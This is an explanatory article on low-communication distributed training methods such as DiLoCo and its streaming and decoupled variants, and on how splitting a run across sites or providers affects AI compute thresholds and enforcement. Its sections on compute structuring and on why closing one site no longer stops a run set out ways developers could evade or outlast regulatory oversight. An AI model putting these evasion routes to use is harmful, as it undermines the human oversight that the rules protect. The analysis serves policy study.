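# Low-communication distributed training and limits on AI training compute

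## Compute limits and what it means to split a training run

Low-communication distributed training is a family of methods for training one AI model on groups of chips at distant sites that rarely exchange data. The best known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Large companies want such methods because few places can supply enough electricity for a very large data center. Smaller groups want them to pool hardware that no single member could afford.

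Some governments have tied legal duties for AI developers to the amount of computation used to train a model, and policy researchers have proposed stricter rules, up to an international ban on large training runs. Several of these rules work only if the computation happens in one visible place or if one cloud company can see all of it. A developer who uses these methods to split a run might fall outside such a rule, or might still be breaking it but be harder to catch, depending on what counts under the rule.

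### Training runs and their compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to text. A training run is the computation that produces those weights. Chips process text in small units called tokens (a word or part of a word), compare the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and calculate the small change to each parameter that would have improved the prediction. This set of changes is called the gradient. The chips apply it, then repeat the process with the next batch of text.

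Researchers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Hardware speed has a confusingly similar unit, FLOP per second, and compute rules use both. For a standard language model the total comes to about

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out the gradient costs about twice as much again, so the sum is two operations plus four. Some models switch on only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for them N is the number in use.

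Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Solving the formula for tokens gives about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text. An Nvidia H100, the chip that policy documents use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a single one would need about 1,200 years. Meta used 16,384 of them, which would finish in about eight weeks at half their peak speed.

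To share a run among so many chips, engineers use data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text, and the groups then combine their updates so that the copies stay the same. They ordinarily do this after every step, for every parameter in the model. A frontier model is also too big for one chip, so the chips within a group must constantly pass intermediate results to one another. This traffic is the main reason large runs have happened in one building. Rahman puts the standard link in a modern data center at 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) or more, thousands of times faster than a 100-megabit home connection. A single site has other advantages. The same staff can maintain all the hardware, and chips that share memory handle breakdowns better.

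Developers have begun to move away from this arrangement because of the electricity it requires. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. It reports that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were each trained across several data centers, at distances the companies have not published. Methods like DiLoCo make it easier to spread out a run, often by having the copies synchronize about 500 times less frequently. A split run, meaning one training run divided among several sites, accounts, providers or owners, is therefore not suspicious in itself.

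### Rules on models, clusters and providers

Compute rules can apply to a model, a cluster or a cloud provider. A model threshold imposes a limit or duty once the total compute used to train one model passes a set figure, wherever the chips are. A cluster threshold applies to the size of one connected group of chips, regardless of how the owner uses it. A provider cap limits the compute that one cloud provider supplies to one customer or run, or requires the provider to report it.

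In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), used all of these approaches. It set a model threshold and a cluster threshold and told the Commerce Department to draft a reporting duty for cloud providers. Commerce then proposed a permanent version of the model and cluster reports (Federal Register, 2024). The European Union and California have passed laws on models. The strictest detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk.

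| Rule | Model threshold | Cluster threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Report above 10^26 operations (10^23 if the data are mainly biological sequences) | Report at 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links over 100 Gbit/s | In effect October 2023 to January 2025 |
| US Commerce proposal, September 2024 | Report any run above 10^26 operations | Report above 10^20 operations per second, with links over 300 Gbit/s | Proposal only |
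| EU AI Act | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing above 10^25 FLOP | None | Enacted |
| California SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports above 10^26 FLOP | None | Enacted |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; prior approval and monitoring above 10^22 | Registration and monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal only |

In May 2026, Rahman listed the European and Californian laws among the enacted rules. California's SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million and also forbids false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks.

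A cluster at the US threshold of 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, would reach the 10^26-operation threshold for a training run in under twelve days at its theoretical peak. In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies likely to exceed the thresholds, and later that year it estimated that between zero and 15 companies did. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, records the proposal as not finalized, and the order behind it ended in January 2025.

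Federal policy has since turned to finished models. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Scher and colleagues set their ban deliberately low. They count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at that time, used about 3 × 10^24. They call their numbers guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Other proposals differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, of which only four give figures, with bans ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is at the permissive end, with a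 ceiling of 10^27 FLOP for training. It also proposes a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, but this applies to the speed at which a finished model runs, not to the size of a training cluster.

How operations are counted matters near any of these thresholds. Commerce would have counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, though chips often perform them as one instruction. Scher and colleagues count either the raw number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so that a developer gains nothing by switching to less precise numbers.

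Rahman's list of enacted rules contains no provider cap, and the American attempts got no further than drafts. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required data centers to check the identity of any customer who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Executive Order 14110 only directed Commerce to propose that US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models.

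*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for giving providers such duties. It notes that airlines already verify passengers and banks keep records on depositors for the state. Cloud companies hold comparable information, since they bill their customers and know in broad terms how their machines are running. They could record how much compute each customer uses, check that customers have filed the reports the law requires, and refuse service to those who have not. The paper argues that the same duties should cover compute that an AI company supplies to itself, because otherwise a developer with its own data centers could avoid them by describing its use as internal.

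### What splitting changes under each rule

The order's model threshold covered "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, regardless of who owned the hardware or how it was connected. A developer who trained such a model across forty sites owed the government the same report as one who trained it at a single site. Splitting a run therefore does not exempt a model from such a threshold, but it can make a failure to report harder to notice, which can matter a great deal in practice. Rahman observes that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data center, because it uses too much power and takes up too much space. A regulator who knows where the giant sites are knows roughly who could be training a giant model, but can't tell this as easily when the training is spread across many small sites.

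Splitting a training run across sites can remove the duty to report under a cluster threshold. The order defined a cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter". Two buildings with 60,000 H100s each would therefore have been two clusters, each below the threshold, even if both were training the same model full-time. Their owner would not have had to report either one under the cluster rule.

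The Commerce proposal changed this definition in two ways, one narrowing it and the other possibly broadening it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that the proposal raised the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, so fewer clusters would qualify. But the proposal also dropped the words about a single data center, so two campuses with a fast enough link between them might count as one cluster. This is uncertain because the operative text still refers to "data center networking", while the explanatory text has only "networking", and a court could read the longer phrase as excluding fiber between cities. Either way, the definition would not have covered low-communication training over slow links, because sites joined by such links would have remained legally separate clusters.

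The reporting duty on cloud providers had a similar gap. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the order treated a foreign customer's model as reportable only if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second in one data center. Under a literal reading, a foreign customer could have used well over 10^26 operations to train a model across two smaller data centers of the same provider without triggering a report.

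Dean Ball, a policy writer, made a broad version of this complaint in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the veto of SB 1047. He argued that if data centers must check only customers who exceed a compute threshold, a customer can avoid the check by splitting a run into pieces, perhaps as few as three or four, and keeping each facility's share below the threshold. This is true of customer checks made one facility at a time, but it doesn't fully support the essay's title, because a developer must still report a 10^26 model however many pieces the run is split into. Ball thought it an open question whether a run could span data centers that belong to different companies, and he did not expect the leading American developers to try.

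Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty to cover split training runs. Under its definition, chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition has no minimum speed or maximum distance. Article V also bars states from breaking up or reassigning chips to bring a cluster below the limit, and it bars rotating small unregistered stocks among sites to defeat monitoring. A run spread over many groups of 16 H100s would therefore still violate the cluster rule, and the only open question would be whether it could be detected, as with a model threshold.

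The choice of 16 chips, however, assumes that each group works alone, and splitting a training run undermines that assumption. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unregistered group working alone could therefore easily reach the monitoring threshold but could hardly reach the threshold for the ban. But Rahman, who is also at MIRI, has simulated groups of this size working together and finds that two would be enough to pass 10^24 within about two years.

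### Compute structuring

Compute structuring means splitting or modifying a workload to avoid a compute rule. The term comes from banking, where American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer who splits a large deposit to stay under that figure commits the crime of structuring, even if the money was legally obtained. A company that trains across three states because no single grid can carry the load is not structuring, because its purpose is not to avoid a rule. Article V of the draft treaty similarly forbids breaking up a cluster to avoid classification. Section 4.2 of the US order, which contained the reporting rules, had no such ban.

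The simplest way to split a training run is to do the pieces one after another. A partly trained model is a file of weights, so a developer can stop, move the file to another account or provider, and continue without a new training method. Whether this evades a compute limit depends on how the rule counts compute across the pieces. The US order counted the computing power used to train a model, which most naturally means the total across all the pieces. The Commerce proposal applied to a single training run above 10^26 operations. It defined training to include later fine-tuning, but did not specify whether two successive runs on the same weights counted as one. *Keep the Future Human* counts the compute of a fine-tuned model as that of the original model, plus the fine-tuning, plus the compute used to prepare the fine-tuning data. Scher and colleagues instead set a separate limit of 10^23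 FLOP on training done after a model's initial training, mainly because thousands of people already have copies of powerful models that predate any treaty.

Kryś and colleagues describe an actor who also splits one training run into smaller workloads, but runs them in parallel with different cloud providers. This is data parallelism across companies. Until recently it was impractical because the copies of the model had to exchange updates too often for ordinary internet connections. Low-communication training makes this form of structuring feasible, though Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it. Each provider would see a customer of moderate size, and recognizing the full training run would probably require information that providers do not currently share.

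A developer might also keep the work in one place and disguise it. Rules that treat training new models differently from running finished ones depend on someone telling the two apart. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably do this with data they already hold, but they list making the classification robust against evasion among the unsolved problems. A developer could combine disguise with either of the other forms, and a parallel piece that looked like routine commercial use would be harder to link to the other pieces.

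### Distributed and decentralized training

Writers use "distributed" and "decentralized" loosely, sometimes for the same thing. Ball's essay calls any run across several data centers "decentralized." Engineers long used "distributed" for any run on more than one chip, but every frontier model is now trained that way, so this usage no longer distinguishes one frontier run from another. Kryś and colleagues proposed a cleaner division based on who is in charge. In their terms, distributed training runs across physically distant pools of compute under one coordinator, while decentralized training uses hardware that many parties contribute, with no central owner in control.

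In their examples, xAI trained Grok 3 in the conventional way, with one company and one location. OpenAI's training run for GPT-4.5 was distributed because it used several locations, but OpenAI alone controlled it. Many contributors on different continents trained INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, while communicating at ordinary internet speeds. Kryś and colleagues class that run as decentralized, though they say no training protocol had become fully decentralized by 2025. The startup Prime Intellect still organized the work, and in many such projects one server still merges the updates. Some startups say they want to build a peer-to-peer network in which machines join without anyone's approval, check one another's work by cryptographic proof, and carry on when some of them drop out.

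Whether a split run is distributed or fully decentralized affects who is legally responsible for it. In distributed training, somebody decides to train the model, pays for the chips and holds the result, and a model threshold binds that party however many sites it uses. A structuring developer may be hard to find, but it is still bound by the threshold. A fully decentralized run would have no obvious party to bear that duty. Thousands of contributors might each supply a trivial amount of compute to a model far above 10^25 FLOP, and none of them would clearly be its developer. Kryś and colleagues worry that such a network would give regulators no evident point of accountability and no off-switch.

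## How models are trained with infrequent synchronization

In a split run, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text. The copies drift apart as they train, so the sites must merge them from time to time to end with a single model. Training methods differ in how long the copies train between merges and in how the sites merge them. The most recent methods also let the other sites continue when one is slow or missing.

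### Ordinary data parallelism

In ordinary data parallelism, the groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model, called learners, average their gradients after every step. For M learners the update is

θ′ = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

where θ stands for the weights before the step, θ′ for the weights after it, and g₁ to g_M for the learners' gradients. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This rule is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), "stochastic" because each gradient comes from a random sample of the text. Language-model developers usually replace it with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to give every parameter its own step size.

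Averaging the gradients from M machines gives the same result as one machine processing a batch M times as large. It also makes the update more reliable, since a gradient from a small sample of text is noisy and averaging M of them divides the variance of the noise by M.

The drawback is that no learner can take its next step until the gradients from all the others have arrived. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) write in *DiLoCo* that these exchanges happen every few hundred milliseconds.

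### Local SGD

An obvious remedy is to synchronize less often. In local SGD, each learner takes H steps on its own, and then all the learners replace their weights with the average. With H = 1, this is data parallelism. At the other extreme, the learners train separately to the end and average their weights once. Researchers had used versions of this idea for years, including to train on mobile phones without the owners' data leaving the device, but nobody had a clear account of how large H could be.

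*Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) gave a convergence proof for convex problems, where the error surface is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. On such a surface, the error of the averaged solution is never higher than the average error of the individual solutions. But this property alone doesn't show that ten learners reach the lowest point ten times faster than one, and that speedup is the reason for using ten.

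Stich's proof follows an imaginary model whose weights are, at every step, the average of all the learners' weights. Nobody has to compute this model. Its path is almost the same as that of data parallelism as long as the real copies stay close to it, so the question becomes how far they can stray. Stich showed that their average squared distance from it is at most

4 × η² × G² × H²

where G limits the size of the gradients. Doubling H can therefore quadruple the squared drift, while halving the learning rate cuts the limit to a quarter. Developers normally lower the learning rate as training goes on, so long gaps between merges do less damage late in a run than early.

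Stich derived from this that local SGD can make as much progress per gradient as data parallelism if H grows no faster than √(T / (M × b)), where T is the number of steps each learner takes and b is its batch size. Learners can therefore merge half as often in a run four times as long, but must merge twice as often if there are four times as many of them. The formula gives only the rate at which H can grow, so a developer can't use it to determine whether 50 or 500 steps between merges is safe.

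Stich's guarantee also doesn't cover neural networks, whose error surfaces are not convex. For these, Stich cited other work that allowed only shorter intervals between merges. In practice, most researchers merged at least every 20 steps. Douillard and colleagues report that Ortiz and colleagues, in a 2021 study of image classifiers, found that quality suffered with 16 or more learners and concluded that local SGD struggles at scale.

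### DiLoCo

DiLoCo keeps the structure of local SGD and changes the way the learners train and merge. One round has five steps:

1. Every learner receives a copy of the shared weights θ.
2. Each learner trains alone for H steps with AdamW, on its own share of the text, and ends with weights θₘ.
3. Each learner calculates its outer gradient, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The learners average their outer gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
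5. An outer optimizer uses Δ to update θ, and the next round starts from the result.

An outer gradient is not a gradient in the mathematical sense. It is the distance a learner has moved during the round, with the sign reversed so that subtracting it takes the shared weights toward the learner's final position. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts the average multiplied by an outer learning rate:

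θ′ = θ − η_out × Δ

If η_out is 1, the new weights are the plain average of the copies, as in local SGD. Treating the movement as a gradient also allows other optimizers in the fifth step. Reddi and colleagues proposed this two-level scheme in 2021 for federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay with many separate owners. Douillard and colleagues found a combination that worked for language models, with AdamW inside each learner, Nesterov momentum for the merge, and hundreds of steps between merges.

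In an example with one parameter and two learners, both learners start at 10.0. After H steps, one has reached 9.0 and the other 9.4, so their outer gradients are 1.0 and 0.6, which average 0.8. Plain averaging would set the shared weight to 9.2. An outer learning rate of 0.7 with no momentum sets it to 10.0 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 9.44, a smaller step in the same direction.

Momentum adds a memory of earlier rounds. The outer optimizer keeps a running total v, which starts at zero, and in a common form of Nesterov momentum each round calculates

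v′ = 0.9 × v + Δ

θ′ = θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v′)

Douillard and colleagues chose the values 0.9 and 0.7. In the first round v′ is 0.8, and the shared weight falls by 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.72) = 1.06 to about 8.94, which is lower than either learner reached. If the learners move down by an average of 0.8 again in the second round, the shared weight falls by a further 1.52, almost three times the 0.56 it would fall without momentum. If they instead move up by an average of 0.5, the shared weight rises by only 0.21, compared with 0.35 without momentum. Momentum thus speeds up movement that continues in the same direction from round to round and damps reversals.

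Douillard and colleagues tried plain averaging and Adam (a close relative of AdamW) as outer optimizers, and both performed poorly. They suspect that Nesterov momentum suits outer gradients because each one combines hundreds of training steps. They also tried sending AdamW's running averages along with the weights. This tripled the amount of data sent without a significant gain, so in DiLoCo each learner keeps its own running averages.

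The researchers tested the method on C4, a collection of web text, with models of 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight learners trained a 150-million-parameter model with H = 500. The learners started from a model that had already been trained for 24,000 ordinary steps, and each took 64,000 more, so they merged only 128 times. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of compute. A single learner that took eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but needed eight times as long. Its better score was an early sign that splitting training across learners loses some efficiency.

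The researchers also tested how well the method would work outside a laboratory. Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. When they sorted the text into clusters, so that each learner saw a different kind of material, the final model was about as good as with random shares. They also discarded outer gradients at random, as if a connection had failed, and let the affected learner continue from its own weights. Even when each learner lost half of its updates, the final perplexity was only 2.1 percent worse. They then changed the number of learners during training. A run that grew from one learner to eight ended at about the same quality as one that shrank from eight to one, and quality depended on the total compute.

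Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that these models were about a thousandth the size of the leading ones at the time. They guessed that larger models would do better because averaging would cause less interference among their parameters. The learners also still had to send the whole model in one burst at every merge, and they sat idle until the result came back.

### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changes DiLoCo so that the learners send the model in pieces and keep training while the data travel. The learners divide the model's layers into fragments and merge the fragments at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, they merge one at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still gets 100 steps of training between merges, and the total amount of data is the same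 as in DiLoCo, but less of it is sent at once. With 24 layers in fragments of three, each merge sends an eighth as much data as merging the whole model.

All the layers keep training between merges, including those not due to be sent. Another method, FedPart, froze the unsent layers to make merging easier. When Douillard and colleagues tried this in their setup, the model's error on unseen text rose by 20 percent. In a model with 18 layers sent three at a time, freezing would leave 15 layers at any moment going through all the computation of training without learning anything.

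The learners also don't wait for the merged fragment. They send their outer gradients, take τ more steps, and only then apply the result to their own weights, by which time those weights have moved. A mixing factor α determines how much of that movement survives:

new weight = α × local weight + (1 − α) × merged weight

In the one-parameter example, the learner that had reached 9.0 might move on to 8.9 while the data are in transit. Ignoring momentum, the merged weight arrives as 9.44. With α = 0.5, the learner continues from 9.17. With α = 0, it continues from 9.44 and loses the work it did on that fragment while waiting. With α = 1, it continues from 8.9 and ignores the other learners. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to ten steps increased the error by less than 0.2 percent. Douillard and colleagues nevertheless recommended a maximum of five, because longer delays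 saved hardly any more time. They also sent the outer gradients as 4-bit numbers, which cuts the volume of data further.

Dividing the model into fragments also reduces the memory needed on the chips. Data parallelism with AdamW stores three numbers for each parameter, the weight and two running averages. DiLoCo stores five, adding the last shared weight and the outer momentum. Streaming DiLoCo can keep the two extra numbers in a computer's ordinary memory and load only those for the current fragment onto the chips. For a 100-billion-parameter model, Douillard and colleagues estimate that this adds about 2 percent to the memory in use on the chips.

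The resulting models performed about as well as models trained with data parallelism. At one billion parameters and H = 30, data parallelism and DiLoCo both reached an error of 2.49, and Streaming DiLoCo reached 2.48. In a longer test on 250 billion tokens, Streaming DiLoCo with H = 100 matched data parallelism's error of 2.45. It did slightly better on two of three benchmarks, but on the third, a set of easy science questions, it scored 41.9 percent against data parallelism's 44.2. The largest model in these comparisons had four billion parameters, and the main experiments used only two learners, which is the easiest case for merging.

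*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a less successful outside attempt to reproduce part of the method. The researchers, who had checked the details with the designers of Streaming DiLoCo, tested the overlap without fragments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training diverged, meaning that the error grew out of control, after about 900 steps with H = 100 and after about 500 with the original paper's recommended settings. The paper concludes that the fragments are crucial for stability. Presumably a late update does less harm when it changes a small slice of the model than when it changes every layer at once. The result suggests that a single component of these methods may not work on its own.

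### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every learner to take part in each merge, so a learner that breaks down can hold up the others. Failures are more frequent in larger systems. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the lockstep. Each learner trains continuously at its own speed. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. The researchers divided their models into 24 fragments and set H to 24, so that one fragment is due for merging at every step. A merge works as follows:

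1. After each training step, a learner reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
3. It then waits a little longer, for a grace window, so that learners slightly behind the others can join.
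4. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and calculates a weighted average of their outer gradients.
5. It applies the outer update and sends the new fragment to all the learners, which replace their own version without stopping.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise be wasted. Updates may arrive up to τ steps late, and the researchers set τ to 2. If a training step takes five seconds, the syncer has ten seconds to complete a merge. If reaching the quorum takes two seconds and merging the fragment takes four, the syncer can spend part of the remaining four seconds waiting for more learners.

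Learners that run at different speeds contribute different amounts of training, and the syncer weights them accordingly:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose a healthy learner takes 24 steps and processes 24 million tokens, which gives it a weight of 24. A slow learner that takes only 12 steps at the full batch size processes 12 million tokens and gets a weight of 12. A learner that has lost half its chips may still take 24 steps, but with batches half the usual size, so it also processes 12 million tokens. It gets a weight of only 6 because smaller batches produce noisier updates.

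The researchers also changed how the syncer averages. They found that outer gradients from different learners are almost at right angles, in a space with one dimension for each parameter, whereas both learners in the one-parameter example moved the same way. Much of the movement therefore cancels, and the average of eight outer gradients of equal length is only about 35 percent as long as each one. To prevent this shortening, the syncer averages the lengths and directions separately and then combines them. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5.

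A learner that drops out for a short time resumes from its old weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a longer absence, it copies the weights and the AdamW averages from a healthy learner, stores any updates the syncer sends during the copy, and applies them afterward. The other learners keep training during the recovery. A new learner joins the run by the same copying process.

### Training through simulated failures

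No one has tested this on a million real chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues wrote a simulator that generates a schedule of random failures for a cluster of a chosen size. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average and that each failure temporarily takes a whole block of neighboring chips out of service. The simulator then calculates the goodput, the percentage of the cluster's time spent on useful training.

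| Training method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, every chip required | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Elastic data parallelism is the stronger of the two conventional methods. After a failure, the whole cluster pauses to reorganize around the remaining chips, whereas in Decoupled DiLoCo only the affected learner pauses. Eight learners on 1.2 million chips have the same goodput as one conventional cluster of 150,000. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares its 88 percent goodput with a 27 percent baseline for data parallelism without elasticity. The 58 percent for elastic data parallelism is a fairer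 comparison because it is the stronger conventional method.

Goodput measures time, not the quality of the resulting model. To test quality, the researchers trained real models on thousands of physical chips and replayed the simulated failures during training. Whenever a block of chips failed in the schedule, the researchers dropped its share of the batch. Learners that returned had outdated weights, as they would after a real breakdown.

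The main test used a 5-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 and one trillion tokens of text and images. At the failure rate of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners averaged 69.8 on seven text benchmarks and 58.6 on seven vision benchmarks. Elastic data parallelism averaged 69.7 and 59.4 at the same failure rate. Without failures, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 and 58.8, and elastic data parallelism averaged 70.1 and 58.7. Scores on individual benchmarks differed by a few points, with neither method consistently ahead.

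After light further training to make them more useful, the models still looked broadly similar, but the gaps on individual tests were wider. On a test of knowledge, the data-parallel model scored 21.4 and the Decoupled DiLoCo model that had trained through failures scored 18.3. On grade-school mathematics, the data-parallel model scored 23.8 and the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 28.7. With only one model of each kind, it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

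In a separate set of runs at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, the two methods had about equal benchmark averages at each size. The 9-billion-parameter model was the largest conventional model in the quality comparisons, but it was trained on only 141 billion tokens. By the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, its training took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, compared with about 3 × 10^22 for the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Even the larger figure is less than 1/3,000 of the 10^26 threshold in the American and Californian rules. Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, but that is still far from frontier scale.

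The method seems to benefit from longer training. For a 2-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly below data parallelism on text after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1) and slightly above it after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5). Douillard, Rush and colleagues argue from this and similar results that the method becomes more competitive with data parallelism as scale increases. If so, small experiments understate how well it would work in a frontier run. Nobody has published a comparison at a hundred billion parameters or more, which would settle this.

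### Mixed hardware and changing numbers of learners

DeepMind also tested a mix of chips, dividing eight learners evenly between two generations of its own AI chips, called TPUs. (The paper's text gives the generations as v5e and v5p, while the results table and Douillard's announcement give v6e and v5p.) The slowest learner was 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers artificially varied the speeds by another 10 percent. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens in three ways.

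When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84 percent, and the model scored 54.4 on text and 37.6 on vision. When it proceeded as soon as one learner had reported, without a grace window, goodput rose to 100 percent but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Most merges then included only one learner, so the copies shared little of what they had learned. With a brief grace window, goodput stayed at 100 percent and the scores recovered to 55.3 and 37.0. The grace window thus accounts for most of the method's tolerance of mixed chips.

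In another experiment the number of learners changed during training, as it would if a company used spare capacity at night. Four learners trained a 2-billion-parameter model throughout, and others joined for part of the run. The total compute was the same in each case. When four learners joined, Decoupled DiLoCo took 75 percent as long as with the original four alone, while data parallelism took 2 percent longer, because moving the model to the new sites and exchanging gradients with them took more time than the extra learners saved. When twelve joined, Decoupled DiLoCo took 62 percent as long and data parallelism took 80 percent as long. Benchmark scores changed little.

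### Why closing one site no longer stops a run

A regulator who finds a conventional training run can stop it by shutting down one data center. If the same run uses Decoupled DiLoCo with eight equal learners at eight sites, closing one site removes an eighth of the computing power, and the other seven finish the remaining work in about 14 percent more time. A replacement site could copy the current model from any of the others and join the run. To end the run, the regulator would have to close most of the sites, shut down the syncer, or compel the developer to stop.

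The syncer is the obvious weak point because all merges pass through it, but it is harder to find than a learner. It runs on ordinary processors and needs far less computing power and memory, so it would not appear in a register of AI chips or stand out by its electricity use. Some methods do not need a syncer. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, the learners exchanged updates directly, although they had to stay in lockstep to do so.

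The simulated failures don't quite match an enforcement action. They were random and temporary and usually hit a small part of one learner, whereas a government that closes a site removes all of it for good and might close several on the same day. Some evidence is closer to this case. Douillard reports that training continued after the loss of entire learners, and the original DiLoCo test produced a usable model even though the number of learners fell from eight to one. Seizing a site should also give investigators the model's weights and leads to the rest of the run, because each learner holds a full copy of the model and is in constant contact with the syncer or the other learners.

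Tolerance of mixed chips also matters because an authority that watches for large orders of the newest processors could overlook a run built from smaller lots of several types, some of them years old. Counting in H100-equivalents, as Scher and colleagues do in their draft treaty, avoids this problem in principle because it includes chips of every generation, but it requires records of the older chips too. The published test covers only two generations from one manufacturer, with a modest difference in speed. Chips within a single learner still have to match, so a developer would need a reasonably uniform group at each site.

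## How much data the sites must exchange

Whenever learners merge, each one has to send a number for every parameter in the model. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of parameters, so a single merge over an ordinary internet connection can take days. Merging infrequently is not enough on its own, so developers also shrink the updates.

### From model size to waiting time

The size of one update in bytes is

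data = N × b / c

where N is the number of parameters, b the bytes per number (4 at full precision) and c the compression factor. Multiplying by 8 and dividing by the speed of the link in bits per second gives the sending time. Learners that keep training while the data travel lose no time unless sending takes longer than the H local steps between merges. Learners that stop and wait spend only this share of their time training:

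H × t / (H × t + s)

where t is the length of a local step and s the length of an exchange. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange 60. Merging after every step keeps the chips busy 6.25 percent of the time, and merging every 500 steps, or about every 33 minutes, raises this to 97 percent.

Unlike in the FLOP formula, N here counts all the parameters, including those that a model uses only for some tokens. Training such a model can take little compute and still require the sites to exchange a lot of data.

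*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates a baseline for training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It assumes plain data parallelism over links of 60 Mbit/s, a typical home upload speed. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 updates. Sending and receiving each update would take about eight days, so the run would last roughly 5,000 years. If the sites merged their updates only every 500 steps, communication would still take about ten years.

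Compression makes up much of the difference. For a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, an update at 4 bytes per parameter is 1.6 terabytes (TB). The table shows how long it takes to send it one way.

| Form of the update | Size | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 1.6 TB | 36 hours | 3.6 hours | 22 minutes |
| 8-bit numbers | 405 GB | 9 hours | 54 minutes | 5 minutes |
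| 150-fold compression | 11 GB | 14 minutes | 86 seconds | 9 seconds |

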